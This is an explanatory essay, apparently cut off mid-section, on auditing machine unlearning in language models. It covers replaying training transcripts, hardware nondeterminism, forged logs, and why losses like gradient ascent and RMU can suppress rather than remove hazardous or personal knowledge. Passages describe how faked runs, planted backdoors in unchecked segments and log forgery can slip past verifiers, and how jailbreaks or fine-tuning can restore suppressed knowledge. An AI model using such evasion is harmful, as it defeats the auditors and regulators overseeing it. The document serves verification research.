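# What a replayed unlearning run proves about a model, and why it does not show that knowledge is gone

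## The unlearning run, its transcript and three claims about the model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses particular content, such as one person's records, a copyrighted book or instructions for growing a pathogen. The provider trains the model, runs the unlearning and makes a claim about the result. The auditor checks that claim for a regulator or another third party.

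Suppose the provider gives the auditor a detailed record of a short round of extra training and states that the model no longer knows how to grow the pathogen. The auditor can repeat the training and get the same model, which confirms that the record is accurate but doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Training, retraining and approximate unlearning

A language model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Most models in the experiments described below have between one and eight billion of them. The weights store whatever the model learned from its training text, but not in any readable order. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn against thinking of a model as a database, because nobody can look up the entry for a phone number and delete it.

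Training sets the weights by many small corrections. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how badly the model predicts them) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient (how steeply the loss changes with each weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Providers of large models save checkpoints routinely during training.

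An unlearning run uses two sets of text. The forget set holds the content the model should lose, and the retain set holds data on which its performance should not change. In the textbook case, the forget set is a precisely listed part of the original training data and the retain set is the rest. In practice, the retain set is often a stand-in, such as a general collection of web pages.

The straightforward way to make a model forget is to delete the forget set from the training data and retrain from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, take this as the standard for exact unlearning, which requires a procedure to produce the same probability distribution over weights as retraining on the retained data would. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two correct retrainings end in different weights. Some exact methods need less computation. One splits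 the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one sub-model. But the provider must have built the model that way from the start, and even this method takes a great deal of computation at the scale of today's language models.

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining. The provider trains the finished model a little further to imitate a model that never saw the forget set. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. In Yoon and colleagues' formal version, the distance between the distribution of unlearned models and the distribution of retrained ones must stay below some tolerance τ. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification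 methods, distinguish distance in the weights from distance in behaviour on inputs related to the forget set. For large language models, meeting the tolerance is usually only a goal. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that approximate methods lack formal guarantees and often rest on heuristic optimisation.

### What the transcript contains

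The record that the provider hands over is a transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a training transcript as the ordered training data, the settings needed to reproduce the run and the series of checkpoints that leads to the final weights. For an unlearning run that comes to:

- the starting checkpoint, which is the trained model before unlearning
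- the batches of forget-set and retain-set data, in the order of their use
- the settings, including the method's loss function, the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight that the retain set gets against the forget set
- the random seeds, and details of software and hardware where these affect the result
- the intermediate checkpoints and the final weights

Jia and colleagues add a cryptographic signature of each batch, so that a provider cannot swap in other data afterwards. If confidentiality is a concern, for example because the forget set contains hazardous text or private records, the provider can hand over only hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the transcript at first. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes this for training runs in general.

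The starting checkpoint needs the most attention because, while an ordinary training run can begin from random weights, an unlearning run always begins from an already trained model. Jia and colleagues require such a run to come with a proof for its starting weights, and for any earlier trained weights those came from. Without these proofs, the auditor learns how the provider got from one set of weights to another, but nothing about the data used to train the first set. This matters because that data may contain more copies of the material in the forget set.

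The auditor can use the transcript to replay the run by re-executing its steps and comparing the outcome with the recorded checkpoints. None of the items listed above measures what the final model knows.

### Three claims that sound alike

"We have unlearned this" can mean any of three things:

1. Execution: the provider ran the stated procedure, on the stated data, from the stated starting checkpoint.
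2. Influence: the forget set no longer influences the model.
3. Extraction: nobody can get the knowledge out of the model.

A transcript is direct evidence about how the unlearning run was executed. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes replay and cryptographic proof systems this way, as tying a claim to a prescribed optimisation or to retained records.

The execution claim can be true while the influence claim is false. If the provider runs a single step of gradient ascent with a minute learning rate, the transcript is accurate and replay will match it, but the model has hardly changed. Serious attempts can fall short too. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 records, then retrained it without 200 of them to obtain a reference, and separately applied three approximate methods to the fine-tuned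 model. To pass, an unlearned model had to show no more sign of having been trained on the 200 records than on comparable unseen text. Its loss on those records also had to move at least half as far as under retraining, with little movement on the other records, and its general predictions, measured by perplexity, could not get more than 10% worse. No tested setting of any of the three methods passed. A method can fail by damaging the model as well as by leaving traces of the records, but either way the result was not the model that retraining would have given. The experiment is small, and Gulati and Wunder do not conclude that every approximate method fails.

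The inference from influence to extraction fails for a different reason: other documents can contain the same fact. If the forget set contains a news article and the retained data contains an encyclopedia entry on the same event, a model retrained without the article will still learn about the event from the entry. Yoon and colleagues accept this. Under their definition, a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer from the retained data.

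Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often a model can still complete text word for word after that text is removed from its training data. They trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. These sequences had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping passages elsewhere in the data, or followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So most of the 40% came from drawing the forget set too narrowly, a mistake that any provider could make and that replaying the run would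 not reveal.

Even with a well-drawn forget set, a model can still infer facts about a person whose records were removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person whose records the provider deletes before retraining. If someone puts that person's address and demographic details into a prompt, the model can infer the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people, without any use of the deleted records.

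Success on extraction does not guarantee success on influence either. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. Suppose nobody can recover any of those solutions after unlearning. If training on them still makes the model reason better than a model retrained without them, the influence of the forget set remains.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the influence claim makes no sense as a statement about weights. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so no one can tell from the final weights whether a given record went into them. They compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and only one was used, the builder could give the spare to the friend who wants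 the used brick back, and leave the castle unchanged. They conclude that the only auditable claim a provider can make is that it ran a particular algorithm.

For deletion requests, this is a strong argument, and it explains why so much effort has gone into checking execution. But correct execution is not sufficient. Thudi and colleagues themselves ask for both a procedure whose properties ensure that it removes the effect of the data and evidence that the provider carried it out correctly. Replay can supply only the evidence. The argument also does not apply to extraction, because what a person can get out of a model depends on its current weights, regardless of how they were produced.

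### Removal and suppression

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in a way that does apply to the weights. Its example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948 and not 1949. If the year had been 1949, the model would have been trained on documents that gave that date. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights it leaves in that world should not differ predictably from the weights it leaves in ours. They may still differ because of randomness in training, but not because of the date.

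To state this formally, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable with two possible values. Let θ be the weights after the original training, which depend on Y, and let U be the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) are the unlearned weights. The procedure fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the weights minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely years, the starting uncertainty is one bit. If the mutual information is zero, someone who has the unlearned weights and no other information about the year can guess it no better than by tossing a coin, whatever computation they run. If a method could read the right year from the weights nine times in ten, the weights would still carry at least 0.53 bits of information about Y.

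Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that nobody could practically guess from general knowledge. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can infer that it wasn't founded a million years ago, and no unlearning procedure could be expected to prevent that inference.

Removal in this sense differs from the influence claim. It can be stricter. If retained documents give the founding year, the weights will depend on the year even after a perfect retraining without the forget set, and the mutual information will stay above zero. It can also be weaker, because it concerns one question at a time and does not cover any style or skill the model learned from the forget set. Removal does prevent anyone from extracting that one fact from the weights alone, but a user who types the year into the prompt can still get it back in the answer.

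Nobody can compute this quantity for a single finished model, because its definition includes cases where the training data said something else. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it by attacking the model and counting the facts they recover. Goel and colleagues also use mutual information, but their variable is a label that marks whether a text belonged to the forget set. A high value shows that the model's internal activations still distinguish such texts from others, which doesn't establish that the model still contains an answer.

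In suppression, unlike removal, the model stops expressing the knowledge in ordinary use but its weights still contain it. The simplest example is a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) give a more elaborate example in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They argue that a provider owes the user evidence of deletion, and they measure that evidence by how differently the original and unlearned models rate the user's data. Their system drafts answers with the original model and discards any draft that is much less likely under the unlearned model. It does well on their measure, but it keeps using the original weights, which still contain everything the user asked the provider to delete.

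Researchers disagree about which methods count as removal and which as suppression. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts methods by their intention, lists gradient ascent as an attempt at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression. Yoon and colleagues put gradient ascent under suppression too. A method's intention is weak evidence of its effect, and *SoK* cites work suggesting that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it.

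### Personal data and hazardous knowledge

The pressure to remove personal data comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Researchers often read it as covering models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this is still debated, and Gulati and Wunder add that the article does not define how to test a model for what remains. A person who objects to the use of their records needs the influence claim. Deleting the records from the training data may not establish the extraction claim, which a person needs if they fear that strangers will obtain their phone number.

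The influence claim matters much less when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues observe that WMDP, a widely used benchmark of questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, does not correspond to any defined part of a training set. The forget set is then a sample of material on a subject, and a document's influence on the model is acceptable as long as no one can use the model to build a weapon.

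Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for this purpose, while data-protection law may demand removal. Suppression seems enough only while the provider keeps the weights private and controls how people query the model. Deeb and Roger stress that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and further training can bring suppressed information back, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train them further. They concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since it could be enough to make the knowledge sufficiently hard to reach. How hard that must be depends on who is trying to reach it and whether they have the weights, and a transcript of the run includes neither.

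## Replaying the run and what a match establishes

Xue and colleagues list five ways to verify unlearning: replay, fingerprints, privacy analysis, performance tests and differential privacy. Replay comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues developed mainly for ownership disputes. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to show a log that a thief with only the final weights could not produce without a lot of computation.

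### Re-executing a segment

The provider saves the weights every k steps and logs the rest of the transcript for every step, with each batch recorded as a list of example indices. The stretch between two saved checkpoints is a segment, and the auditor checks it in four steps:

1. Load the logged checkpoint Wₜ.
2. Obtain the examples that the log lists for the next k steps, and compare them with their signatures.
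3. Run the k training steps on those examples with the logged settings, which gives the auditor's own weights W′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. Measure the distance d between W′ₜ₊ₖ and the logged checkpoint Wₜ₊ₖ, and accept the segment if d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

The distance can be the Euclidean distance over all the weights at once. The tolerance δ allows for small numerical differences between the two parties' computers.

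Each segment restarts from a logged checkpoint because these small differences grow. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same initial weights and batches. They measured the distance between the repeated model and the original as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. This fraction was about 0.001 for single steps but reached 0.955 over the whole run, so the repeated model ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

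Before replaying anything, the auditor has to establish where the first checkpoint came from. If the provider says that training began from random weights, the auditor can use a statistical test to compare each layer's weights with the claimed random distribution. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps on one model and a single step on another. But an unlearning run starts from a trained model, so the auditor also needs the chain of earlier proofs that leads back to random weights. If the auditor has already verified a run in the chain, it can look up the result. An honest provider's chance of passing is the product of its chances for each run in the chain, so three runs with a 95% chance each give about 86%.

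For a large model, the first run in the chain is the original training, which takes far more compute to check than the unlearning. An auditor who skips that check can still verify everything after the starting checkpoint.

### How large a difference to tolerate

The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay. For the upper limit, Jia and colleagues use the distance between two models that different parties trained from scratch. That suits a dispute over ownership, but it is much too wide for unlearning, because an unlearning run is short and leaves the weights close to where they started. With a tolerance that wide, the auditor would accept the untouched original model as the output of the unlearning run.

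Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They divide the error by the distance that the segment moved the weights:

e = ‖Ŵ − W_end‖ / ‖Ŵ − W_start‖

Ŵ is the auditor's result, and W_start and W_end are the logged checkpoints at the two ends of the segment. If the provider skipped the training and logged the same checkpoint twice, e equals 1 no matter how small the learning rate was. If the provider trained the segment as logged, e is near zero. The verifier sets the tolerance by training its own model, replaying segments of that run and multiplying the largest error by ten.

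Even this can produce a loose test. For one of the three model types, an image classifier whose GPU operations did not repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly fabricated run passed because the only faked segment the verifier drew contained 35 genuine steps out of 50, which kept its error at 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers store weights with a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently. Training software often times several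 versions of an operation and chooses the fastest, so even the same GPU may add in a different order next time.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the effect by recomputing every logged checkpoint ten times. For a small image classifier, the largest error was about 10⁻⁸ on the original GPU and 10⁻⁷ on a different type of GPU. When they stopped the software from choosing among versions, the error fell to exactly zero on the original GPU but rose to 10⁻⁶ between GPU types. Low-precision number formats, which most large models use, increased the errors by a factor of up to a thousand. Their largest model had fewer than six million weights, so an auditor of a language model would have to measure the error for that model instead of using these figures.

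*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic computation, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible computation, which it defines as giving the same result bit for bit on different hardware. People often confuse the two. The "deterministic mode" in common training software provides only determinism, so it is of little use to an auditor who doesn't own the provider's type of GPU.

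### Making the replay exact

One way to make the auditor's replay match the provider's run is to log how the provider's machine rounded. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), both parties compute in 64-bit precision and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Hardware differences affect only the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so the rounding usually erases them. But when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one GPU may round it up while the other rounds it down. The provider therefore records which way it rounded values near the halfway point, and the auditor follows that record wherever its own rounding differs.

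With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a 117-million-weight language model, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor had to correct only about 20 roundings per step. The rounding log took about 20 MB per step. Training was 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. A provider who knows the auditor's GPU could round the few near-ties in its own favor. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves very little room for manipulation, but leave a full analysis to later work.

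When a replay can reproduce the weights exactly, the auditor can compare hashes and no longer needs the provider's intermediate checkpoints. If the hashes differ, a binary search through the run finds the first checkpoint where the parties disagree.

Donaghy and colleagues avoid the rounding log by fixing the order of every sum in advance, along with the other choices that differ between machines. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights this way and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get identical bits. However, according to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

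Rhyner and colleagues' own method makes the order of addition irrelevant. It applies to training in a 4-bit number format, whose values have so few digits that a 32-bit sum can often hold the result without rounding. The system identifies the sums that might be rounded and recomputes them exactly. In runs of 200 steps on an eight-billion-weight model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical training states. The overhead was 12% to 61% for the larger inputs they tested. A provider that unlearns in a 16-bit format cannot use the method, but the experiment shows that exact replay is possible at the scale of a real unlearning run.

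All three methods require the provider to have trained in a particular way. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the work to the auditor instead. It shows how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order the operations in matrix multiplication, and reproduces their results exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplications make up most but not all of the arithmetic in training, so this does not yet allow a complete exact replay.

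### When the auditor cannot check everything

A full training run may have too many steps to repeat, so Jia and colleagues have the auditor rank the segments by how far they move the weights and replay the few largest in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Honest updates tend to be small, whereas a faked log usually has a large jump somewhere. To test this, they joined the logs of two unrelated runs. The jump at the join was far larger than any honest update, so replaying the largest update in each epoch would find it, while replaying one random step per epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of doing so. A provider who knows how many updates the auditor will replay can design a fake log to evade the check, so Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks.

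Nguyen and colleagues rely on random checks alone. The provider commits to its checkpoints by publishing their hashes before the verifier draws the segments to replay. If the provider never computed a share s of the segments and the verifier replays n of them, the run's probability of passing is at most about (1 − s)ⁿ. With n = 10 and a tenth of the run faked, that bound is 35%, and between 31% and 49% of such runs passed in their experiments. When half of the run was fake, none passed. To catch 95% of runs with a tenth faked, a verifier must replay 29 segments.

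They also tried to detect fakes without replaying anything, using statistics that the provider reports for each step, such as the size of the gradient. Only re-execution caught fabricated runs. The statistics did barely better than chance, because a provider can copy them from genuine training.

The evidence in *SciCheck*, from November 2026, is still limited. The largest model had about 500,000 weights, and nobody tried to design a fake to pass the test. A provider who tampers with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would escape detection unless the verifier happened to draw that segment, and the chance of that was 1.5% to 12% in these runs. The protocol also doesn't yet check that the segments join up or that the last one ends at the submitted model. The whole process took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, nearly all of it because the verifier trains its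 own model to calibrate the checks.

### A worked example

Most of these difficulties come from the length of ordinary training. Suppose a provider runs 150 steps of unlearning on a model with seven billion weights, stores each weight in 2 bytes, and saves a checkpoint every 10 steps. One checkpoint takes

7 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 14 GB

and the run produces 15 of them after the starting checkpoint, or 16 in all.

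| What the provider keeps | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 checkpoints | 16 × 14 GB | 224 GB |
| The same, with the optimiser's state | 224 GB + 15 × 56 GB | 1,064 GB |
| The starting checkpoint and one after every step | 151 × 14 GB | 2,114 GB |
| For exact replay only: the starting checkpoint and 15 hashes | 14 GB + 15 × 32 bytes | 14 GB |

An auditor who starts in the middle of the run needs the optimiser's saved state. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. At 4 bytes each, they add 56 GB to every checkpoint except the first, where both are zero. An auditor who starts from the beginning doesn't need the stored averages, because the replay recomputes them.

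The replay also needs little computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If every step uses 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the run covers about 2.5 million tokens and needs roughly 10¹⁷ operations. Hardware that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish in about nine minutes. Even if exact arithmetic made the replay 6.8 times slower, the worst figure for *OPEN-1B*, it would take about an hour. Training the same model on two trillion tokens would take around 800,000 times as much computation.

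So the auditor can replay all 15 segments, not just the largest updates or a random sample, and the provider cannot hide anything in an unchecked segment. The auditor should replay straight through from the first checkpoint to the last, which also confirms that the segments join up, and then compare the result with the provider's deployed model.

### What a match proves

Let W₀ be the starting checkpoint and W_T the final weights after T steps. Let B₁ to B_T be the batches, M the settings and r the random seeds, and write U for the unlearning procedure. If a replay of the whole run matches, the auditor has established that

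d(U(W₀; B₁, …, B_T, M, r), W_T) ≤ δ

This means the final weights are within δ of what this procedure produces from these inputs. With exact replay, δ is zero. If the auditor instead restarts at each checkpoint, the inequality holds for each segment separately, and the small errors may add up over the run.

A match rules out a different learning rate and undisclosed data or extra training, apart from whatever the tolerance lets through. It also means that evidence about the procedure from other experiments applies to a run that took place. It doesn't show how the provider chose the settings, and the provider may have tried fifty combinations and submitted the one that looked best.

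Deeb and Roger define removal as I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the fact that the model should lose. The replay formula has no variable for knowledge, so it would hold just as well if B₁ to B_T were lessons in growing the pathogen and U were ordinary training. The auditor can notice this by reading the batches and settings, but that is a judgement about the procedure, and the match doesn't help the auditor make it.

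Cryptography can replace the replay without changing this conclusion. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the provider proves that it carried out each update correctly on data and weights it had committed to, without revealing them. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for unlearning, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) extends the idea to approximate unlearning in models that clients have adapted to their own private data. This helps when the provider won't show the auditor its weights, but the proof still shows only that the updates were carried out correctly. It is also slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one training step on a model with ten million weights, compared with six seconds for their own method on a model of the same kind.

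*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes these step-by-step proofs from proofs that certify a single property of the training or its result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes the second approach and proves how a committed language model scores on an evaluation that the auditor chose. Such a proof is about the model itself, but the score is only as informative as the evaluation.

### Why the weights and the log cannot define unlearning

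Thudi and colleagues argue that different datasets can lead to the same weights. This is a problem for repairing the formula by adding the condition that training without the forget set could also have produced W_T. Their formal version of the argument also covers logs. They say that a model could have come from a dataset if there is a valid log for it, meaning a sequence of checkpoints and batches from that dataset in which every step replays to within the tolerance. Proof-of-learning applies the same standard.

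A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. The same sequence of checkpoints may therefore have two valid logs, only one of which shows the model training on a certain record. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, there are datasets for which this happens. Adding the log to a definition of unlearning doesn't help, because both logs pass.

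An auditor can therefore check only the algorithm. Thudi and colleagues require that the procedure ensure removal and that there be evidence it was executed correctly. A matching replay can satisfy the second requirement, but it has no bearing on the first, which concerns U in general rather than any one execution. Meeting the first requirement doesn't satisfy the second either. A certified procedure comes with a proof of what it removes, but it guarantees nothing about a particular model unless somebody verifies that the provider used it.

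Thudi and colleagues' proof about logs assumes that floating-point rounding prevents an auditor from demanding an error of exactly zero. This assumption is a bigger gap now than it was in 2021, because exact replay makes that demand reasonable. Under that standard, two batches with nearly the same average no longer count as equivalent. Two identical records still produce identical weights, so the basic point survives, but an auditor should expect to meet the problem less often.

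### The dispute over forged logs

In experiments, researchers have forged training logs that appeared to exclude data the model had learned from. Forgery is more worrying for unlearning than for ownership disputes, because the provider makes the unlearning claim and also holds the genuine log.

The reply came first in *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* and then at greater length from Suliman and colleagues. They compared the errors from replaying forged logs with those from replaying honest ones, which the earlier work had not done. In most of their tests, the forged logs produced clearly larger errors, often by a factor of 10,000 or more. In the cases hardest for the auditor, which used a low-precision number format, the two errors were sometimes about the same size, though not consistently throughout a run.

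An auditor can therefore catch the known forgeries if it sets the tolerance well, which takes some care. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on its own GPU and adopts that as the limit. The auditor would then reject an honest provider's log from a different GPU, where the error could be 10⁻⁶. They report that Baluta and colleagues take the strictest view and treat any error as a sign of foul play, which Suliman and colleagues considered unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. The exact methods of 2026 weaken that objection, at least for providers who adopt them from the start.

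Whether someone could forge a log with no error remains open. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may give exactly the same update. Almost none of these batches would consist of valid training examples. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that finding one that does is computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

The dispute matters less for approximate unlearning. The procedure trains on the forget set, so the transcript lists that data openly and the provider has no reason to pretend that those batches contained something else. Forgery threatens claims that data was absent, such as a claim that the provider retrained without certain records, or that the data behind the starting checkpoint held no further copies of them.

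Suppose the auditor has replayed all 150 steps bit for bit, the final weights are those of the model in use, and the log is genuine. The provider has then given all the evidence of correct execution that an auditor could ask for. Whether the procedure removes the knowledge depends on what gradient ascent, RMU and similar procedures do to a model when they run exactly as described.

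## Why a correctly executed run can leave the knowledge in the weights

The settings in the transcript include the loss function, and a matching replay confirms that the provider's training program minimised it as stated. However, with the loss functions used in gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, a model can have a low loss and still contain the knowledge.

### What the losses measure

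In gradient ascent, the loss is

L_GA = E_f[log π_θ(y | x)]

where θ stands for the weights, x for a question or the opening of a passage in the forget set, and y for the text that follows it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x, and E_f is the average over the forget set. This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed.

Reversing the loss doesn't reverse the training, because the original training computed each update from the weights at that moment, ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁), while the unlearning run computes its updates starting from the finished model. Later training updates also built on earlier ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that learning doesn't split into separate contributions from each document, so nothing guarantees that a few local updates will produce the weights of a model trained without the forget set.

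The gradient ascent loss also has no minimum, since the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the earlier example of the World Health Organization's founding year, with 1948 and 1949 as the options, a model that never learned the answer would give each year a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If training pushes the probability of 1948 down to 0.01, the loss falls to about −4.6, but the answer can still be recovered because the correct year is the one with the low probability. Had the founding year been 1949, the same procedure would have pushed down the probability of 1949 instead. The weights therefore still depend on the fact, and the run has not removed it in Deeb and Roger's sense. With thousands of possible answers, the suppressed one is harder to identify, but a low loss is still no evidence that the dependence has gone.

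Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger write it as

L_GD = −L_forget + α L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on the two sets and α is the weight of the retain set. With α = 0, this is gradient ascent. The loss is low for any model that predicts the forget set badly and the retain set well. According to Ren and colleagues, the forget term amounts to raising the model's output error whenever forget-set text is in the prompt.

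RMU works on the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next one while the model reads a text. Its loss is

L_RMU = E_f‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α E_r‖h_θ(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖²

where

- h_θ(x) is the vector of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads x
- h_ref(x) is the same vector in the model before unlearning
- x_f and x_r are texts from the forget set and the retain set, and E_f and E_r are averages over those sets
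- u is a fixed random vector of length 1, with entries drawn from between 0 and 1 according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025)
- c is a positive number that sets how long the target vector is
- α is again the weight of the retain set.

The smallest possible value is zero, which a model reaches when every forget-set text produces the activations c·u and every retain-set text produces the same activations as before.

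A simple switch achieves this without removing anything. Suppose the chosen layer gains a detector g(x) that equals 1 on forget-set text and 0 on everything else, and the layer then passes on

h_new(x) = (1 − g(x)) h_ref(x) + g(x) c·u

Both terms of the loss are now zero. All the original weights are still in the model, and anyone can restore the original model by setting g to 0. A similar switch just before the output would satisfy the gradient difference objective. Ren and colleagues describe a published method, Gated Representation Unlearning, that adds a gate of this kind and freezes the original weights. A model retrained without the forget set would have ordinary activations on that text, far from c·u, so its RMU loss would be higher than that of the model with the switch.

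Some evidence suggests that training can produce something like a switch even with gradient ascent and RMU, which do not install one explicitly. Ren and colleagues report work on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, that compared a model's activations on forgotten, retained and never-seen authors. If the model had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors, its activations on them should have resembled those on never-seen authors. Instead, after unlearning, the activations on retained and never-seen authors stayed close together, while those on forgotten authors formed a separate cluster. The unlearned models also failed on ordinary questions when the same prompt included a forget-set question.

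To create a clear case, Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second. Accuracy on retained birthdays was 82%, while accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, even though the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change.

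A normal run can also leave most layers untouched. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which used a close relative of the RMU loss with the same retain term, updated only three consecutive layers. In a model with 32 layers, an exact replay of such a run confirms that the weights of the other 29 did not change, but it does not measure how much of the knowledge those layers hold.

### Two settings with the same loss

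*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. The input x is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is always x. A trained model might have a = 1 and b = 1.

To unlearn the task, the provider pushes the output towards zero. The removal loss is

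½ E[(abx)²] = ½ a²b²

because x² is always 1. Its gradient is ab² for a and a²b for b, and at a = b = 1 both equal 1. One step with a learning rate of 1 therefore leads to a = 0, b = 0 if the provider updates both parameters. If the provider freezes b and updates only a, the same step leads to a = 0, b = 1. In both cases the output is zero for every input and the removal loss is zero, the lowest value it can have.

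Now someone trains the model on the task again. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradients are b(ab − 1) for a and a(ab − 1) for b. At a = 0, b = 1, these are −1 and 0, so one step with a learning rate of 1 brings a back to 1 and the loss to 0. At a = 0, b = 0, both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights.

| Weights after unlearning | Output | Removal loss | After one step of further training |
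|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | a = 1, b = 1, every answer correct |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | a = 0, b = 0, no change |

A replay of either run passes, because each pair of weights is exactly what its run produces. The two models also have the same output and loss. Even a = 0, b = 0 resists only plain gradient descent, since an attacker could restart training by first nudging b slightly away from zero.

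The example is about how easily a capability returns, which is not quite the same as whether a fact is still stored. By Rosati and colleagues' measure, neither model's output carries information about the right answer. The answer comes from the new training data, and b = 1 doesn't record it. Rosati and colleagues also prove that pushing a representation to a constant target, as RMU's forget term does, can leave the model as responsive to further training as before.

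A small extension gives a model that does store facts. It answers two yes-or-no questions with the outputs ab₁ and ab₂, where a = 1 and b₁ and b₂ record the right answers as +1 or −1. An unlearning run that updates only a can set it to 0, which makes both outputs zero. Suppose someone then trains the model on the answer to the first question. The gradient for a is −b₁² = −1, and the gradients for b₁ and b₂ are zero. One step restores a to 1, and the model also answers the second question correctly. The training data never included that answer, so it must still have been in the weights after the unlearning run. If the run had set b₁ and b₂ to zero as well, the same training would have recovered nothing.

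### Where the changes land in a language model

Because nobody can read a language model's weights the way one can read b₂, researchers compare the model before and after unlearning to see whether the run changed the parts that store the knowledge or the parts that retrieve it.

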